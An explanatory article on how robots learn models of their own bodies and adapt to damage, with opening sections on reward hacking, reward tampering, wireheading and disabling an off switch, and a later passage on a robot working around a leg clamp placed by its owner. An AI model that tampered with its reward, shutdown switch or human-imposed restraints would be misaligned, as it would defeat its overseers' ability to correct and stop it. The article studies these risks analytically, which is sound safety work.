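# How learned agents represent their own hardware, and what this implies for tampering

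## What an agent's model of its own hardware is, and what counts as tampering

A robot can learn how its own body works by moving its joints and recording what its sensors pick up. From this data it can build an internal model that predicts where its arm will end up, and use the model to plan a reach or detect that a motor has failed. Roboticists call this a self-model. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. In the broad sense, a self-model is any internal representation that lets an agent predict how some part of itself will behave or change. An agent's substrate is the physical stuff it runs on and acts through: body, sensors, motors, computer, stored program and power supply.

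Most research on self-models concerns arms and legs. An AI agent also depends on something that scores its behaviour, a program that its developers can replace and a switch that turns it off. People who work on AI safety worry about these parts because an agent with enough physical or digital access could interfere with any of them. Whether a given agent would do so depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether it represents the part, whether it can affect the part and whether it has any reason to.

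### The loop of observation, action and reward

Suppose a household robot picks up litter. It has a gripper arm, a camera, a battery, a computer in its base and an off switch on its back. A scoring program on the same computer uses the camera picture to add a point whenever a piece of litter goes into the bin.

At each step, the robot receives an observation (the camera picture and its joint angles) and picks an action (a command to the motors). One step later it gets a reward (the points just added) and a new observation. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write this history as $S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2$ and so on, where S is the state of the environment as the agent receives it, A is the action and R is the reward. The quantity to maximise is the sum of all future rewards, $R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$, so a long trip across the room to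 a full wastepaper basket can be worthwhile even though it delays points.

A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In a modern robot it is often a neural network, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that actions that preceded high total reward become more likely. A policy can link a wrapper on the left of the picture to a left turn without predicting anything.

A forward model uses a copy of the motor command to predict the sensory result before it arrives. An inverse model works out which commands would produce a desired movement. *What's Next*, a paper on planning in robots, takes both definitions from the neuroscientist Kawato. Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, describes both models in the iCub, a humanoid robot modelled on a four-year-old child. The forward calculation is easy, because a chain of matrix multiplications converts the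 joint angles into the position of the hand. The inverse calculation is harder, because the iCub has seven joints in each arm and three more in the torso, while the position and orientation of a hand fix only six quantities. Many different postures therefore give the hand the same position and orientation, and the software has to search for a good one.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto place the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". They put a robot's motors, linkages and sensors outside the agent because the agent cannot change them arbitrarily. They also put the computation of reward outside, even when it happens within the robot's casing, because it defines the task. The formalism still allows an agent to learn a great deal about how its reward is produced.

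This is a sensible way to state a learning problem, but it is a stipulation that a physical robot may violate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even an abstract score has to exist somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle get at it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the opposite premise, that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one, the secure feedback assumption. The paper considers this assumption satisfied in many present uses of reinforcement learning, because in a simulation the reward travels outside the simulated world, and in many robotics laboratories the machines that compute it are well away from the robot. The household robot has no such protection, since its score is in a computer in its own base, within reach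 of its arm. It is what *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an embedded agent, an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

### The parts an agent might represent

A model of the whole robot would have to cover at least six parts.

| Part | What a model of it would predict |
|---|---|
| Limbs | Where the gripper will be when the joints take given angles, and what the arm will hit on the way |
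| Sensors and motors | What the camera will show after a turn; how far a worn wrist motor will really move |
| Computer and power supply | How long the battery will last; that no commands go out once the computer stops |
| Stored program | How the robot will behave tomorrow if someone installs a new version tonight |
| Reward channel | What score will arrive if the bin, the camera or the scoring program changes |
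| Off switch | That a press halts the motors and the computer |

An agent can model one row without modeling any other. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a robot collects empty drink cans. Its learning agent receives one fact about its own hardware, whether the battery charge is high or low, and decides whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot and the agent gets a reward of −3. Other components run the arm, so the agent represents its power supply only coarsely and its arm not at all.

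By contrast, a recent humanoid robot has a model of its body's shape but not its physics. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained the model on camera images and on proprioception, the robot's internal sense of where its joints are. For any posture, the model predicts which points in space the body will fill. It doesn't include a battery or a scoring program. For reaching, the researchers trained a separate model of the left hand, because the hand takes up so little of the body's volume. The robot brought a hand within 100 millimetres of a small lamp in 44 of 50 trials. But the model has no physics, and an external support had to keep the robot upright when it copied whole-body human movements.

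*Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a self-model as a representation of a robot's physical shape and structure, whereas *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) refers to a robot's own dynamics, meaning how it moves under its motors. Chen and Tan (2026) warn in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a model can reproduce pictures of a robot well and still put the joints in the wrong places. The claim that a robot has a model of itself is therefore incomplete without a description of what the model covers and which predictions it gets right.

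Hoffmann follows the researcher Barbara Webb in using "representation" only for something that stands in for the body, so that the agent can work with it even when it cannot use or sense the body directly. Some competent behaviour may not require a representation in this sense. On one hypothesis described in Hoffmann (2022), *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, an octopus reaches for food by pointing the base of an arm at the target and sending a bend down the arm until the suckers touch something, so it may not need to know how long the arm is. By the same test, the household robot represents its reward channel if it can work out, with no cloth in sight, what would happen to its score if a cloth covered the camera, but not if its behaviour merely changes when the score does.

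### Tampering, reward hacking and wireheading

There are several ways for the household robot to get points that its owner would not want to give it.

It could tip the bin over and pick everything up again. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The camera, the scoring program and the score all work as built, and the fault lies in what the designers chose to reward. Amodei and colleagues give nearly the same case, a cleaning robot that makes messes so it can clean them up.

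A robot scored on how much litter it puts in a bin could hold a screen in front of the camera and play a film of litter falling in, so that the scoring program runs correctly on false information. It could also edit the program to count each wrapper as a thousand. Both are tampering, which means changing the process that scores, corrects or stops an agent instead of doing the task that process is meant to judge. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats tampering with the reward function's inputs separately from tampering with the function itself, because different designs prevent them.

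An agent could write the largest possible number into the memory location that holds the reward. This is wireheading, the special case of tampering in which the agent sets the reward signal directly. The word alludes to electrodes in the brain, which rats have used to stimulate themselves. The agent could also glue its off switch in place. This doesn't change any score, but it is still tampering, and Kumar and colleagues classify it that way.

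Authors use these terms differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) uses "reward hacking" as the umbrella term and divides it into reward gaming, like the tipped bin, and reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues call it wireheading when an agent rewrites the scoring program, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) extends the word to any manipulation of the measurement process. The online guide *Clarifying wireheading terminology* limits it to tampering with the reward signal, which is the most useful choice because it leaves a separate name for each case. Newer work on language models adds examples of agents without bodies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts reward tampering in the same class as a coding agent that rewrites the tests meant to check its work.

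The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Choosing a better reward fixes the problem of the tipped bin, but it doesn't stop an agent that can overwrite whatever reward it gets. That agent has to be designed so that it cannot reach the reward signal or has no reason to.

The line between tampering and other reward hacking is still unclear. If the robot dangles one wrapper on a string and dips it into the bin a hundred times, it could be gaming a badly written rule or feeding the rule false inputs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, and acknowledges that the boundary between them is fuzzy. Everitt and colleagues offer the most careful answer available. They define tampering as breaking a condition that the designers took for granted, such as the agent leaving the scoring code alone. Nobody can therefore identify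 tampering from the agent's physical actions and their effects alone. For example, turning the camera to the wall is tampering if the owner assumed that it would stay on the bin, but routine if the robot needs the same camera to navigate.

### Two routes to tampering

Suppose the camera stands on a shelf, and one day the robot bumps into it while exploring. The camera now points at a window, and the scoring program counts passing birds as litter dropping into the bin, so the robot receives many points. The learning algorithm makes the actions that came before the points more likely, and after enough repetitions the robot heads for the shelf every morning. It learns this by trial and error, without a self-model or any need to predict anything about cameras, shelves or scores.

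How likely this is depends mostly on the set-up. Kumar and colleagues observe that the risk grows with the size of a single action. A robot that chooses among whole errands, such as "rearrange the shelf", is far fewer steps from an accident than one that chooses among small wrist movements. The risk also grows when the scoring equipment is among the things the robot has to handle anyway, and it shrinks if all learning takes place beforehand, on old data. Trial and error cannot reinforce an act that has never happened, so a policy that learns only this way has to stumble on the trick, or something close to it, before it can repeat it.

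The other route is foresight. Here the robot predicts that a film in front of the camera would bring points, and plays the film for the first time on the strength of that prediction. No single work supplies the following checklist, but it puts together what several of them require. For an agent to tamper by foresight, it must

1. represent the channel, well enough to predict what a change to it would do;
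2. have some way of affecting it;
3. value the result.

Everitt and colleagues use fewer conditions. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Both conditions describe the agent's situation, so they can hold even if the agent is unaware of them. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a real system would come to exploit such an opportunity, but they refer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension, as it does in the bumped shelf example.

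The third item is contentious. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent that plans ahead may not value reward, even if it was trained on it. Such an agent picks plans by what it has learned to value, and reward shapes those values only when it arrives unpredicted. A child learns early that sweets predict a certain reward. Later the child learns that some signal in the brain predicts the same reward, but because sweets already predict it, the signal does not become attractive in its own right. In the same way, a robot that already predicts its points from "litter in the bin" might learn all about its score register and remain indifferent to it.

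In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne instead consider an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. It may conclude that the goal is for the reward itself to be sent, and no observation can refute that. While the scoring program works properly, "put litter in the bin" and "make the number go up" fit the record equally well. This argument is compatible with Byrnes's. He describes a learning process in which whatever predicts the reward first tends to keep the credit, while Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe an ideal reasoner for which the order of discovery should not matter. Which description better fits a given trained system is an empirical question.

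The checklist is most useful when one item is missing. A program that can describe its power supply in detail but has no means of touching it satisfies only the first item. A robot strong enough to crush its own off switch, but with no representation of what the switch does, satisfies only the second. It might still break the switch, but only by accident or through trial and error, and these can be hard to tell apart from outside. Kumar and colleagues can measure how far a reward signal has drifted from its true value, but they admit they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to maintain the equipment.

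### Why body models are informative, and where the comparison may fail

The body is the only part of the substrate for which there is real evidence. An experimenter can damage a leg and see whether the agent's predictions change. In an engineered robot, the experimenter can also read the model directly. Hoffmann explains that in the iCub, for example, a given parameter is the length of the forearm. Work on bodies has also shown how much an agent can do with a partial model or none, so skilled control of a thing does not necessarily imply an inner picture of it.

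Trained neural networks, like brains, have no labels showing which physical part an internal value represents. Even in neuroscience, Hoffmann describes the body schema, the working representation of posture, shape and size that guides movement, as an umbrella notion for a range of findings and not a mechanism that anyone has located. Anyone looking for a network's representation of its off switch faces at least the same difficulty.

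The larger doubt is how an agent would acquire the model. A robot uses its arm for nearly everything it does, and every movement provides new data about the arm, so a learning system has both a use for an arm model and the means to build one. Knowing where the scoring program is stored would help with few household tasks. The off switch is even harder to learn about, because pressing it stops the robot's camera along with its motors, so the robot can't observe what happens next. At most, it finds on restarting that the clock has jumped. It would have to learn about the switch by inference, by watching what happens to other machines, or from what people have written about switches.

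## Robots that learn models of their own bodies

Engineers usually write a robot's body model by hand, entering the length of each link, the axis of each joint and the shape of each part. The control software treats these figures as fixed, so when a leg snaps or a technician bolts on a longer gripper, the robot plans movements for a body it no longer has. Since the 2000s, a few laboratories have tried to have robots learn the model themselves.

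### The four-legged robot of 2006

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported the first physical robot that could recover the layout of its own body with little prior information. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The researchers fixed the number of limb segments at eight and allowed only flat arrangements of them, but did not specify which segment joined which. The software's model of the body could therefore be one long chain or any branching tree.

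The robot then went through a cycle:

1. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A search program built 15 candidate bodies, each a small physics simulation, and adjusted them until they roughly reproduced the recorded tilts.
3. The program looked for a new movement on which the 15 candidates disagreed most, meaning that their predicted tilts were furthest apart.
4. The robot performed that movement, and the program went back to step 2 with one more recording to fit.
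5. After 16 movements, the program took the most accurate candidate and searched in simulation for commands that would make it walk forward. The robot then tried the gait for real.

Step 3 finds movements that distinguish between the candidates. Suppose that in some candidates a certain limb hangs from the main body, and in others it hangs from the tip of another limb. The robot can't tell which is right from a movement that produces the same tilt either way, but it can from one that tips the body over in one case and barely shifts it in the other. Searching for such a movement in simulation takes only computing time. Each run used roughly 250,000 simulations but only 16 real movements, whereas the researchers estimated that learning by physical trial and error would take hundreds or thousands of tests on the machine.

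To test whether the choice of movement mattered, the researchers ran two simpler versions with the same number of movements and about the same amount of computing. One performed 16 random movements and did all its modelling afterwards. The other kept the cycle of moving and modelling but chose each movement at random. Each version had 30 runs on the intact robot and 30 on the damaged one.

| Result | Random movements, then modelling | Cycle with random movements | Cycle with chosen movements |
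|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct layout | 7 (23.3%) | 8 (26.7%) | 13 (43.3%) |
| Mean model error in cm, intact robot (standard deviation in brackets) | 9.62 (1.47) | 9.70 (1.45) | 7.31 (1.22) |
| Mean error in cm in the length of the damaged leg (standard deviation in brackets) | 5.60 (2.98) | 4.55 (3.22) | 2.17 (0.55) |

Even with well-chosen movements, 17 of the 30 runs ended with the wrong layout. With so few runs, the difference between 13 and 8 correct runs could easily be luck. The errors in centimetres are better evidence, because their differences are large compared with the uncertainty in the averages. They also suggest that alternating between moving and modelling does little good by itself, since on the intact robot the errors in the middle column are hardly smaller than those in the first.

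The robot cannot check its candidate models against the correct one, but the researchers found that when a run's candidates agreed with one another, their error tended to be lower (a moderate rank correlation of 0.425). They used agreement to pick one of the 30 runs, and used that run's best model for the rest of the work. The walking results therefore show what is possible with a good self-model, and a typical run's model may do worse. The researchers searched for a gait 30 times with this model and tried all 30 gaits on the robot. The distances it travelled did not match the predictions exactly, probably in part because of friction. Still, the gaits showed a clear forward trend, which 30 random movement sequences did not.

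The robot then lost part of a leg. Its modelling cycle restarts when the sensor readings stop fitting the model or when an outside signal arrives, and this time the search kept the known layout and varied only the size of the limbs. After another 16 movements, the estimated length of the broken leg was off by about 2 cm on average, compared with a true length of 9.7 cm. The new model produced a different gait, which kept the robot moving forward. Varying only the limb sizes made the search easier but limited the robot to identifying the kind of damage its designers had allowed for.

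### An arm that can tell a dead motor from an added part

Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* likens the 2006 models to stick figures. A stick figure may be enough for walking across a floor, but a robot reaching past a vase needs to predict how much room its elbow takes up.

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, replaced the stick figure with a neural network that answers one question: if the joints take these angles, how far is this point in space from the robot's surface? In symbols,

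$$d = F(C(X), K(A))$$

where X is the point, A is the list of four joint angles and d is the distance, which is zero on the surface. C is a small network that processes the point, K one that processes the angles, and F one that combines the two. Anyone who wants the whole shape can query many points and mark those where d is zero.

To generate training data, the arm moved at random while five depth cameras recorded its shape. Recording 7,888 real poses at about 8 seconds each took some 17 hours, and training took about a day on one graphics processor. The network could then predict the arm's shape from joint angles alone, to within about one per cent of the size of the workspace.

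The software can use the same network to plan movements. To touch a ball, it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the joint angles until the predicted distance at points on the ball's surface falls to zero. To avoid a block, it rejects any pose that brings the distance at the block's surface too close to zero. In simulation, with a 20 cm block in the way, the planner found a route in 95 of 100 tasks, and 92 of those routes were free of collisions.

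There is also some evidence that the network, though trained only to predict distances, had learned reusable information about how the joints move the arm. The researchers took K, the part that handles joint angles, and trained two extra layers on top of it to predict the position of the arm's tip. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network that had not first learned the arm's shape.

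In the damage test, the part most relevant here, the researchers made two separate changes to the arm. They unplugged the data cable from one motor, which left that joint stuck at 90 degrees, and they attached a 3D-printed plastic stick to the end of the arm. The software compared the shape the network predicted for the commanded angles with the shape the cameras recorded. The two differed by a small, known amount on the intact arm, and the difference jumped after either change.

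A jump shows that something has changed, but not what. To narrow it down, the software runs the model backwards. Instead of predicting a shape from joint angles, it starts from the observed shape and searches at random for the joint angles that best fit it. With the motor unplugged, the inferred angle for that joint was always around 90 degrees, whatever the command, so the software diagnosed a dead motor. With the stick attached, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the motors were working and the arm's shape must have changed.

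This reasoning works only because the researchers limited the possible explanations to two, leaving combinations and more complicated changes to future work. A camera knocked out of place would presumably raise the error too, and the software doesn't include an explanation for that case.

To recover, the arm moved at random to collect new observations, and training continued from the old model. Retraining needed 50 examples and took 8.13 minutes on average.

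### Learning from video

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) modeled a small arm using one ordinary camera instead of five calibrated depth cameras. Their network takes a point and the joint angles, and predicts whether the arm fills that point and whether the camera can see it there. Adding up the predictions along each line of sight gives a silhouette, and training reduces the difference between this silhouette and the real one. The researchers used 10,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels for training and validation, and held out another 2,000 for testing.

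A single image doesn't measure depth directly. The method gets around this because the first two joints turn the whole arm about its base, so a fixed camera gets the same views as a camera circling a stationary arm. The software has rotation matrices for those two joints built in, and the network has to learn only the effect of the other two. The description in the paper's abstract of a method that needs no prior knowledge of the arm's kinematics is therefore slightly overstated.

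For the damage test, Hu and his co-authors fitted the arm with a bent link. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera images, but they matched again after further training on images of the bent arm. Hu suggests that a home robot might one day notice a bent arm after bumping into furniture, adjust and keep working. The experiment falls short of that. The arm was black and blue against a plain background, an external camera recorded it, and the researchers could check the predictions only against flat images because they had no independent measurement of the arm's three-dimensional shape.

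The models described so far represent shape but not forces. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a legged robot with a camera on its body and a network that predicts the robot's next state from recent images and motor commands. To predict well, the network has to account for how the robot's mass is distributed, how much its feet slip and how long its sensors lag. It does so implicitly, without a separate number labelled "friction".

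Soft robots pose a different problem, because a rubber finger has no joint angle to measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, trained a network to predict how each point on the body will move if a motor command changes slightly:

$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u$$

Here, I is the camera image, x is a point on the robot, δu is the change in the commands and δx is the resulting movement. J, the Jacobian, is a grid of numbers with one column per motor. On a robot hand, the column for an index finger motor should have large entries when x is on that fingertip and entries near zero when x is on the thumb. The network learned which motor moves which part without labels. MIT, where the team works, calls the method Neural Jacobian Fields.

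A person first chose a safe range for each motor, and the robot then carried out random commands for two to three hours in front of 12 cameras. After this training, the software needed only one camera and could choose the δu that would produce the desired movement about 12 times a second. On a rigid hand with 16 joints, the error was under 3 degrees per joint and under 4 millimetres at each fingertip. A cheap 3D-printed arm with loose joints traced shapes in the air to within 6 millimetres on average.

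The researchers also glued a rod with 350 grams of weights to a soft, wrist-like platform, which made the platform tilt visibly at rest. Without retraining, the system still brought it to within 7.3 millimetres of its target. This resilience differs from that of the unplugged arm. The controller uses each new picture to correct the remaining error, so it can compensate for the weight without identifying what changed, much as some controllers with no separate body model cope with damage.

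The method assumes that the robot moves slowly, and it works only when a picture shows the state of the body. Li and colleagues point out that an outside camera may not show whether a robot's foot is touching the ground. MIT's *Robot, know thyself* adds that the network must be retrained for each robot and has no sense of touch or force.

### Finding the right body to model

Hu's software could separate the arm from the background because nothing else in the picture moved. A household robot shares its rooms with people, and perhaps with another robot of the same make, so it could learn its body model from the wrong body, which would make the model useless. The humanoid study led by Yurun Chen (not Boyuan Chen, who led the work on the arm) begins with this problem.

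A fixed camera films the robot beside a person or a second robot, and an existing image program cuts out the two silhouettes. The robot's own sensors supply 29 joint angles and the direction it is facing. One network turns these sensor readings into a short list of numbers, and another turns each silhouette into a similar list. After training, the list for the sensor readings should closely resemble the list for the robot's own silhouette.

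The system learns which silhouette is which from timing, without labels. The robot's current posture must fit one of the two silhouettes in the current picture, but will usually fit neither in a picture from another moment. Training therefore rewards the system for rating the current picture as a better match than the other pictures in a batch of 32.

The remaining step is to choose between the two silhouettes in a picture. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their similarities to the posture, the first silhouette gets the weight

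$$\alpha_1 = \frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + e^{s_2/\tau}}$$

and the second gets the rest. The researchers set τ to 0.003, which makes the choice very sharp: a lead of just 0.01 in similarity gives a silhouette about 97% of the weight. A person's outline changes independently of the robot's joints, so favouring it does not help the system tell one moment from another. Favouring the robot's outline does. Infants appear to use a similar match between felt and seen movement. The method needs careful tuning, though. With τ at 0.3, accuracy fell to 69%.

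The researchers compared the trained system with four vision-language models, which are general AI models that take pictures and text. These models received the same scene and joint angles but had no training for the task. Guessing at random between the two bodies would be right half the time.

| System | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Trained matching system | 99.69% | 99.50% |
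| Variant with equal weight on both silhouettes | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |

The comparison is uneven because one system had trained on thousands of pictures of this robot and the others had not. Some of the low scores are also odd, because a model that understood it was looking for a robot could have told it from a person without using the joint angles. The wording of the question or the form of the images may therefore explain part of the gap. The scores for the two identical robots are more informative because a model can't tell them apart by appearance. These scores suggest that the general models available in mid-2026 could not, without training, match a list of joint angles to the right body, though later models may do better.

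The test with identical robots took place only in simulation, and the researchers made each scene by pairing two robots simulated separately. The system also ignores where a body stands and how large it looks, so it could not distinguish the first robot from a second one in the same pose, facing the same way. It recognizes a body as its own when the body moves in step with its joint sensors, so it would also mistake a robot that copied its movements well enough for itself.

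After the system picks out the robot's silhouettes, it uses them to train the three-dimensional body model. The researchers evaluated this model by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true silhouettes divided by their combined area. A perfect prediction scores 1. The model scored 0.902, the same as one trained on perfectly labelled silhouettes.

They then deliberately swapped the self and other labels in a growing share of the training pictures. With 90% of the labels correct, the overlap was 0.867, and the model began to predict faint "ghost" parts of the robot where the other body stood. The overlap was 0.716 at 70% and 0.522 at 60%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information about which body is which, it fell to 0.107. The robot's body can thus still be learned when some labels are wrong, but the wrong labels introduce errors into the shape the model predicts.

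With correct labels, the model was good enough for some demanding movements. In 10 of 14 planning tests, the robot's left arm reached a lamp behind a board by passing through a round hole 20 centimetres across.

### What these models leave out

A full model of the household robot would need to cover six parts. The models described here cover the limbs and, to varying degrees, the motors and sensors. None of them predicts the behaviour of a battery, a stored program, a reward or an off switch. The first-person video model comes closest to representing the computer, because it includes the sensing delay. A slow computer would presumably lengthen that delay, but the network would learn it as part of how the body responds, without identifying the computer as the cause.

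Designers set the limits of these self-models in advance. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) describes a six-legged robot that represents damage as a list of 18 binary digits, one for each leg segment, where zero means the segment is missing. A search program simulates different lists until one reproduces the rocking that a motion sensor records as the damaged robot walks. It identified the damaged legs correctly in 16 of 18 tests, taking about ten minutes each time. Both mistakes came in the four tests with a single damaged leg, where the program also identified a healthy leg as damaged. The paper explicitly excludes sensor faults. If the motion sensor were faulty, the program could still only explain the readings as missing leg segments.

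*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey by Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), makes the same division. It describes a robot that keeps learning after its release in terms of five components: policy, perception, memory, planning workflow and body. The body component covers calibration, shape, and the state of sensors and motors. Such a robot may well change its own policy, but its body model does not include that policy. The survey finds that current safeguards largely overlook updates to the body component.

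The following is inference, which none of these experiments tested. A mismatch between a command and its effect can reveal outside interference as well as wear. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, people pulled out one of the arm's cables and attached a stick to the arm. The software detected both changes but could not tell an unplugged motor from a burnt-out one. To attribute a change to a person, a robot would need a model of people and what they do to robots, as well as a model of its arm.

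A robot might not need to know what caused a change in its body to work around it. Suppose the owner of a four-legged robot clamps one of its legs to slow it down. A process like the one from 2006 would find that the leg no longer moved as predicted, provided its candidate bodies allowed for a stiff joint. It would then search for a gait that restored forward movement. The robot would overcome the restraint by the same method it uses to recover from a broken leg, without representing the clamp as a restraint or having any goal beyond walking.

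Changes to the program or the reward, by contrast, do not affect the prediction error of these models. All of them take commands or joint angles as input and predict what the body will do. If the owner installs a new program that sends different commands, the body still responds to each command as before, so the predictions remain correct. If someone rewrites the scoring program, the arm still goes where the motors send it, and the prediction error does not change.

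## Robot controllers that cope with damage without a separate body model

After the four-legged robot of 2006 lost part of a leg, its software first estimated the leg's new length and then searched for a gait that suited it. Many later robots skip the estimate. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* calls the first approach self-modelling and the second control adaptation, which means searching for commands that work without first working out how the body has changed. A corrected self-model has other uses, such as sensing forces, while control adaptation only finds a better way to do the current task.

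If control adaptation works well, a robot's recovery from injury is poor evidence that it has a self-model. However, a neural network trained only to walk might form an internal model of its body because such a model helps with walking.

### Searching a stock of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) worked with a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Before the robot was damaged, a search program tried millions of gaits in a physics simulation of the intact robot. It grouped them by the share of time each leg spent on the ground and kept the fastest gait it found in each group. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

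When the real robot slowed down, it worked through the map:

1. It picked a gait with a high predicted speed, with some allowance for gaits whose speed was uncertain.
2. It tried the gait and estimated its speed with an onboard depth camera.
3. The software corrected the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones.
4. It repeated these steps until a gait it had tried reached 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

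Most of the time saved comes from the third step. When a gait that relies on a missing leg performs badly, the robot also lowers its predictions for similar gaits, so it does not need to try them all. The researchers tested four kinds of damage: one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg removed and two legs removed. The robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to adapt. Its new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged body.

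The software never identifies the broken part. It does depend on a body model, but the engineers used that model beforehand, in the simulator. The map also ends up containing information about the injury. After the robot lost its middle left leg, the fast gaits remaining on the map included those that used that leg least, so a person who knows what the six numbers mean could work out which leg was gone. The software uses this information only to look up the fastest gait.

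A robot modelled on the brittle star, a relative of the starfish with five flexible arms, works with even less information. In *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*, Kano, Sato and colleagues (2017) gave every arm the same rule. Each arm moves slightly at random and senses the ground's reaction force. If that force helps the robot move in its intended direction, the arm pushes against the ground; otherwise it does nothing. The equations stay the same when an arm comes off. The remaining arms settle into a new pattern of movement within a few seconds, because each arm's push changes the forces on the others. Live brittle stars seem to rely on the ground in a similar way. When the researchers pinned three of them on a stage so that their arms touched nothing, the arms lost their coordination, then regained it once the animals were back on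 the floor.

The designers supplied the direction of travel and the angle at which each arm leaves the body, but nothing in the robot registers that an arm is missing. A robot can therefore cope with damage without representing it, at least when crawling across a flat surface.

### Adapting from recent movements

Walking is harder because a robot can fall over, but a very simple controller can still cope with some faults. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a simulated robot with two of its 12 motors weakened at a time. The policies were trained on 44 pairs of motors and tested on the other 22. An ordinary network, with no description of the body and no memory beyond its previous command, stayed upright in 88% of the test runs. A network whose wiring followed the robot's joints,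 limbs and trunk stayed upright in 94%. When both were trained only on healthy robots, the ordinary network did better, at 69% against 60%. Building the body's layout into a network therefore does not seem to replace training with weak motors.

Other policies have a memory, which lets them gather information about the body or its surroundings as they run. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a policy trained in simulation kept turning the cube after researchers strapped several of the hand's fingers together or put a rubber glove on the hand, though its training included neither. The researchers did not count successes under these conditions, but they noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a run, presumably because the policy's memory did not yet hold enough information about how the cube moved.

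Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, applied this idea to whole bodies. They trained a single walking policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. The policy receives a record of recent sensor readings and commands, but no description of the robot it is controlling. The record can go back 896 time steps, or about 18 seconds, and is kept after a fall, so one failed attempt can improve the next.

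The researchers then changed real robots in ways that training had not covered. They locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot by overriding the commands to it. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. On stilts, it took a few unsteady steps before it found a stable gait. After the researchers cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then began to swing its thighs widely enough to move forward. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked on its third. These results come from video demonstrations, with no count of failures.

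The locked knee is close to the case of the owner who clamps a robot's leg, but it happened on a real machine. People deliberately restricted the robot, and the policy adapted to keep it moving.

The policy may form an internal model of its body. Liu and colleagues recorded the average activity of its second layer during 4,096 simulated runs on four humanoid robots. The recordings looked alike in the first second, but by five seconds they had separated into clusters, one for each body. The policy's internal state therefore carries information about which body it is in. But the four robots also move differently, so a network that only kept a running summary of recent movements would produce clusters too. Liu and colleagues did not run a stronger test, which would be to transplant the activity recorded on one robot into a run on another and see whether the gait changed to suit the first robot's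 body.

### Explicit and implicit estimates of the body

The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) distinguishes explicit methods, which estimate physical quantities such as a mass or the strength of a motor, from implicit methods, which extract useful information from recent experience without trying to recover those quantities. LocoFormer is implicit, and its policy has the form $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of readings and commands and $a_t$ is the next command.

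Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, split this calculation in two (this is a different team from the one that worked on soft robots):

$$\hat{\phi}_t = f(h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, \hat{\phi}_t)$$

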